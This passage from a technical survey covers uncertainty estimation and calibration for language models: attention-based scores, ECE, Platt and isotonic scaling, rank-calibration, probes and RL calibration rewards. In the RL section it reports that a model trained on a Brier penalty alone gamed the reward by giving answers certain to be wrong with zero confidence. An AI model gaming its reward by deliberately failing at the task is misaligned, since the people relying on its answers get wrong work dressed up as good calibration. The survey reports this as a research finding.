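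Their overall figures combine the questions from all datasets before computing AUROC. A score can then do well by separating an easy dataset from a hard one, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either. Hajji and colleagues noticed something similar with Mistral-7B. A version of RAUQ gave higher uncertainty to unanswerable questions about a passage than to answerable ones, but the signal was less distinct within the unanswerable questions.

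They also averaged the attention over all heads instead of selecting one per layer. This raised the combined AUROC by 0.004 to 0.007 for five of the six models and lowered it by 0.006 for Gemma. Vazhentsev and colleagues had selected heads because they found that averaging largely hides the difference between right and wrong answers. Both findings can hold if the tuned $\alpha$ gave attention little influence on the score.

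### Attention and errors in code

One wrong token can break a program even if every other token is correct. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* tests whether attention can find that token. Its attention-weighted score multiplies each token's uncertainty by one plus the attention it receives from later tokens, then selects the tokens with the highest products and averages their probabilities. A simpler score ignores attention and selects the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

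The tests covered 14 models and three tasks: fixing bugs, repairing security flaws and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment. For bug fixes, a fix counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly. After a calibration step that fitted each score to the observed results, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better) was 0.177 with attention and 0.176 without it. The probability of the least likely token did better than both, at 0.166.

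For revisions that answer a reviewer's comment, scores based on all tokens were best at ranking the results. The paper suggests that a comment often allows several good changes, so a low probability may only mean the model had alternatives. Using attention from later tokens was meant to reduce the influence of these harmless choices, but it made little difference here either.

### What attention weights mean

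UQAC assumes that attention shows which earlier tokens the answer relied on. RAUQ assumes only that attention to the preceding token tends to be lower when the model is wrong, and CSL assumes only that some attention heads favor words whose probabilities predict correctness. RAUQ and CSL could therefore help predict errors even if attention doesn't explain the answer.

There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. Hajji and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which attention weights in deeper layers became more uniform and agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. This is plausible because a token with a small value vector contributes little even if its attention weight is large. UQAC has to correct the raw weights before using them, because models put a lot of attention on the first token of the prompt and on nearby tokens, regardless of what those tokens mean. UQAC treats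 attention to nearby tokens as a distraction and reduces it, but RAUQ uses that attention as its signal.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how much RAUQ depends on attention by replacing attention with Layer Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each part of a layer contributes to the output by adding up the effects of small changes between a neutral input and the real one. They applied this method to the layer that combines the results of the attention heads, split its values into one part per head, and left the rest of RAUQ unchanged. Over seven datasets, the average PRR was 0.444 with attention and 0.440 with the gradients.

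They conclude that RAUQ could work on models without standard attention. Both quantities may measure how strongly a token depends on the one before it. Or RAUQ may need only a number of roughly the right size at that place in the formula. Removing attention, which amounts to setting every weight to 1, lowered PRR on the same seven datasets to 0.329, so the size matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report a test that replaces each weight with a constant, such as the head's average over many texts, which would show whether the differences between tokens matter too.

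## Turning a ranking into a calibrated probability

AUROC and AUARC measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score can rank them perfectly and still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and a score gives every right answer a value between 0.0006 and 0.001 and every wrong answer a value below 0.0004. The score's AUROC is 1, but if its values were read as probabilities, they would mean that at most one answer in a thousand is right.

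Scores can also be well calibrated without ranking the answers. If half the answers are correct, a score of 0.5 for every answer matches the overall accuracy exactly but gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore warns that a low calibration error can be misleading on its own.

### Why a likelihood is not a probability of being right

The exponential of sequence likelihood is the probability of the exact wording, so even a correct 200-token solution whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.97 gets only about 0.002.

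The exponential of a weighted likelihood is a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of any event. With a weight of 0.8 on the country, the correct World Cup answer scores 0.76 and "France won it" scores 0.47. The calculation doesn't ensure that 47% of answers that score 0.47 are right. Checking this requires a set of answers already labeled as right or wrong.

Lin and colleagues say that only the ranking matters for a confidence measure before calibration, which they treat as a separate step.

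### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. An example with 100 answers and two bins:

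| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.13. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. If all 100 answers were in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.66 and the accuracy 0.61, so the ECE would be only 0.05. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Many papers use ten bins of equal width. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a variant with the same number of answers in every bin.

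The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a change in the score isn't enough to tell which of the two has changed.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* reports a case of good ranking with poor calibration in its experiments on UQAC, a method that traces a final answer back through its reasoning. The table gives the paper's averages over nine models on MATH.

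| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| Average token probability | 0.690 | 0.415 |
| UQAC | 0.695 | 0.258 |
| Self-consistency, from five sampled answers | 0.795 | 0.158 |

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a score whose values are almost all close to zero has an ECE of about 0.500. The average token probability is probably too high instead, because most tokens in a solution are easy to predict.

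### Fitting a curve to labeled answers

Post-hoc calibration leaves the model alone and learns from labeled answers how to convert its scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ws + \beta)}}$$

where $s$ is the score. Suppose the fit gives $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1.5$. The weighted score of −0.27 for the correct World Cup answer becomes 0.72, and the −0.75 for the wrong one becomes 0.50. As long as $w$ is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC.

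Platt scaling therefore cannot improve the ranking of a score that ranks badly. If the score is nearly unrelated to correctness, the best fit is an almost flat curve, and every answer gets a probability close to the overall accuracy. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* reports that this happened in earlier work on program repair, where all the calibrated values fell into one bin. The paper counts the occupied bins as a separate measure and disregards ECE when only one bin is occupied.

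Isotonic regression does not assume a logistic shape. It fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Wherever a higher-scoring group has lower accuracy than the group below it, the method merges the two and assigns their combined accuracy to every answer in the merged group. In the earlier example of six ranked answers, the only ranking mistake was a wrong answer in position 3 above a right one in position 4. Isotonic regression merges these two and assigns the six answers probabilities of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

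Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC. Here it rises from 0.889 to 0.944. AUROC can't fall on the answers used for fitting, but the gain comes from using their labels. On new answers, the ties may remove a useful distinction.

The example also shows how isotonic regression overfits, since it assigns a probability of 1 to the top two answers based on only two labels. The code-revision paper used Platt scaling instead because its datasets were small. With many thousands of labels, isotonic regression is less likely to overfit and can fit a relationship that a logistic curve would miss.

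A single curve also assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability of being correct for every kind of input. The code-revision paper tried local scaling, which groups similar inputs and outputs and fits a separate logistic curve to each group. This improved calibration most for revisions that answer a reviewer's comment, and less for repairs. Because local scaling can give two answers with the same score different probabilities, it can improve or worsen the ranking.

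All these methods inherit the errors in the labels. If a judge model supplied the labels, the fitted curve estimates the probability that the judge would accept the answer.

### CSL's calibration check and a change of questions

Lin and colleagues calibrated CSL with a standard tool from the scikit-learn software library, which fits a logistic curve by default. They then drew reliability diagrams, which plot the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. They judged the probabilities to be "overall quite calibrated" but did not report an ECE.

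The result shows that a curve fitted on one set of questions works on similar ones. It is weak evidence for CSL itself, because the diagrams show only CSL, and the plain sum might look just as good after the same fitting. On CoQA, even a constant confidence of 0.92 would put a point almost exactly on the diagonal. The diagrams also leave out bins with fewer than ten answers, which removes noise, but on CoQA these may well be the low-confidence bins an operator would most want to check.

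A curve that works on one dataset can fail on another even if the score separates right from wrong equally well on both. Suppose the scores of right answers have the same distribution as before, and so do the scores of wrong answers, but overall accuracy changes from $a$ to $a'$. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability changes from $p$ to $p'$ as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

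Mistral-7B answers 92% of CoQA questions correctly and 53% of Natural Questions. If the datasets differed only in this accuracy, a score calibrated to a probability of 0.95 on CoQA should correspond to about 0.65 on Natural Questions. AUROC would be identical on both, so it would not reveal the change. An operator who knows the new accuracy can correct for this with the formula, but real changes of dataset usually alter the score distributions as well. Thresholds for LARS, the scorer trained on labels, failed similarly when moved from arithmetic to trivia.

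The balanced test sets in the UQAC experiments cause the same kind of shift. If a model's real accuracy is 80%, a score that is well calibrated at that accuracy would look overconfident on a sample where half of the answers are wrong.

### Rank-calibration

*Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a weaker requirement called rank-calibration. An uncertainty measure meets it if lower uncertainty always goes with higher expected quality. The values can be on any scale, so the requirement applies to both entropy and log-likelihood. It also applies to confidence scores, where higher confidence must go with higher expected quality.

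The rank-calibration error compares two positions for each answer: its position by uncertainty and its position by the average quality of answers with that uncertainty. The error is the average gap between them. Suppose a score divides answers into three equal groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Share at least as confident | Share at least as accurate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
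| Medium confidence | 0.9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Low confidence | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error is the average of the last column, 0.22. If the top two groups exchanged accuracies, it would be zero.

Isotonic regression assumes this property. If expected quality never falls as confidence rises, a step function can turn the score into a calibrated estimate without reversing the order of any two answers. But rank-calibration does not ensure that a score is useful. If accuracy rises only from 0.79 to 0.81 between the lowest and highest confidence, the rank-calibration error is zero although the ranking is almost random. A constant score also has an error of zero. Rank-calibration error can replace ECE when scores have no common scale, but it should be reported with AUROC or a similar measure.

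### When several answers are valid

A likelihood can also be low because the model spreads probability over several good answers, and a fitted curve would then convert it into a low probability of being right. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, try to detect this case from the shape of the output distribution. They assume that a confident model gives high probability to a few sequences and very little to the rest, however many good ones there are.

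They use beam search, which keeps many promising partial texts at each step, to find 100 likely outputs per input. From these they compute two scores:

$$\mathrm{Ratio} = \frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(k)}}, \qquad \mathrm{Tail\ thinness} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{(i)}^2$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely output. They choose $k$ on a validation set, and they rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 before computing tail thinness. An invented example with only four outputs and $k = 4$:

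| Output probabilities | Highest | Ratio | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 97 | 0.94 |
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.48 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 0.48, 0.18, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.48 | 2.8 | 0.32 |

The highest probability is the same in the last two rows, but both new scores favor the row with two strong candidates. Tail thinness still penalizes variety. If four moons of Jupiter each had a probability of 0.25, the score would be 0.25, lower than for any row in the table. The ratio avoids this only if $k$ is larger than the number of good answers, which fits the finding that translation and summarization usually needed a larger $k$ than question answering.

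Flores and colleagues tested two small models, BART and Flan-T5, on nine datasets after training them for each task. By "calibration" they mean the rank correlation between confidence and output quality, so their results measure ranking and don't include ECE. One of the new scores had the highest correlation on six datasets with BART and four with Flan-T5. The best results were in translation, where tail thinness had a correlation of 0.78 for Russian to English with BART, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier score. On CNN/DailyMail news summaries, its correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.30 for a method that measures entropy with parts of the model randomly switched off.

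The correlations are absolute values, so a score that ranked outputs in reverse would be rated as highly as one that ranked them correctly. This matters most for the small correlations. The method also cannot distinguish two valid answers from two contradictory ones. If a model assigns a probability of 0.48 each to "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", it gets the same scores as a model that assigns 0.48 each to two good translations.

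### Trained readers of model internals

A probe trained on labels to predict correctness can output a probability directly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares such a probe, which reads the model's internal state after it finishes reasoning, with the confidence the model states in words. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQ, a question set on which the model was only 27% accurate, the paper reports an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913 for the probe, and an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812 for the stated confidence.

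The model's stated confidence thus ranked its answers fairly well but was far too high. The paper labels TriviaQA, where accuracy was 73%, as in-distribution but does not label EntityQ that way, so the probe apparently stayed calibrated despite a large drop in accuracy. The Bayes calculation above would predict worse calibration for a fixed curve on a single score. A probe can do better if it detects which questions the model has little information about.

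*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with a classifier that used only features of the text, a comparison that many studies of probes lack. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.81 and an ECE of 0.014 and 0.024, which further scaling reduced to about 0.01. The text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.77, so most of what the probe detected was visible without access to the model's internals. The probe's AUROC also fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after the paper's controls. Its very low calibration error therefore gives too favorable an impression of how well it separates right from wrong.

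In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) track how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer as it answers a multiple-choice question. They summarize this path with eleven geometric features, such as how sharply it changes direction, and train a logistic regression on them. The regression had a better area under the risk–coverage curve than the probability of the chosen option in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset.

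Despite the title, that measure depends only on ranking. The training also gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. If 10% of answers are wrong, the regression is fitted as if half were, so its estimates of the error probability will generally be too high without correction.

### Training models for calibrated answers

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts the Brier penalty for the confidence the model states. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$, the expected reward is

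$$p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr]$$

This is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore scores best by stating its true chance of being right, and it can score higher by raising that chance.

Without the first term, which rewards correctness, the best expected reward for a given $p$ is $-p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of zero when $p$ is either 1 or 0, so a model can get the maximum reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. This happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier penalty alone ended with an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0.005 on part of a modified HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With the reward for correctness included, accuracy was 0.63, ECE 0.042 and AUROC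 0.64.

Even when a model keeps trying to succeed, its ECE can improve because it learns its average success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The agent's average confidence had started at 0.475, though only 5.7% of steps succeeded, and the paper attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. The Brier score after training was 0.044 to 0.054, while a constant confidence of 0.057, the success rate, would have scored 0.054. Ranking also improved somewhat, with two versions of the training raising AUROC in the early steps by 0.053 and 0.082 over a control.

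*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without having it state its confidence. The method, CSR, samples eight answers to each training question. In addition to the reward for correctness, a right answer gets more reward if the other samples agree with it, and a wrong answer gets more if they disagree with it. At test time, the confidence is $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, where SE is the semantic entropy of 16 samples.

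They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives ECE and then AUROC, each averaged over the four datasets.

| Training | Confidence from | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Semantic entropy | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness only | Semantic entropy | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
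| RLCR (correctness and Brier penalty) | Stated confidence | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| CSR | Semantic entropy | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

RLCR lowers ECE but also lowers AUROC for every model, which Yu and colleagues attribute to confidence becoming nearly constant. CSR improves both. The comparison somewhat favors CSR, because it uses 16 samples per question while RLCR takes the stated confidence from a single answer.

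CSR's calibration also varies between datasets of new questions. For Mistral, ECE is 0.097 on HotpotQA and 0.251 on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions.

Without retraining the language model, they also fitted a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to estimate confidence from the similarities among the samples. Its average ECE was 0.029 with the Llama model before CSR training and 0.031 after it, both far below the 0.108 that CSR reached with semantic entropy. CSR training still raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.792. So for an operator who has suitable labels, better ranking may be a stronger reason for CSR training than lower calibration error.

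### Which uses need a probability

A ranking is enough when the number of answers to check is fixed. A help desk that can review 12 of 100 answers only needs to know which 12 have the lowest scores. A ranking is also enough to choose the best of several answers to one question, or to decide what to check first.

Meeting a target accuracy requires labels but not necessarily a probability for each answer. An operator who wants 95% of released answers to be right can measure accuracy above each candidate threshold on labeled questions and pick one that meets the target. This works with raw CSL scores but, like a fitted curve, fails if the questions change.

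A system needs a probability to decide whether the risk of a wrong answer justifies referring it to a person. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a referral, the system should refer an answer when $9(1-p) > 1$, that is, when the probability $p$ that the answer is correct is below about 0.89. Users who see "80% confident" next to an answer also need that number to be accurate. A system that chooses between answers from two models needs calibrated probabilities too, because a CSL score of −0.3 from one model may correspond to a different accuracy than the same score from the other.

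Anyone who relies on such probabilities has to keep checking them against recent answers. For example, if the average confidence over 400 newly labeled answers is 0.80 but only 70% are right, the gap is more than four times the standard error of about 0.023, and the operator should refit the curve.
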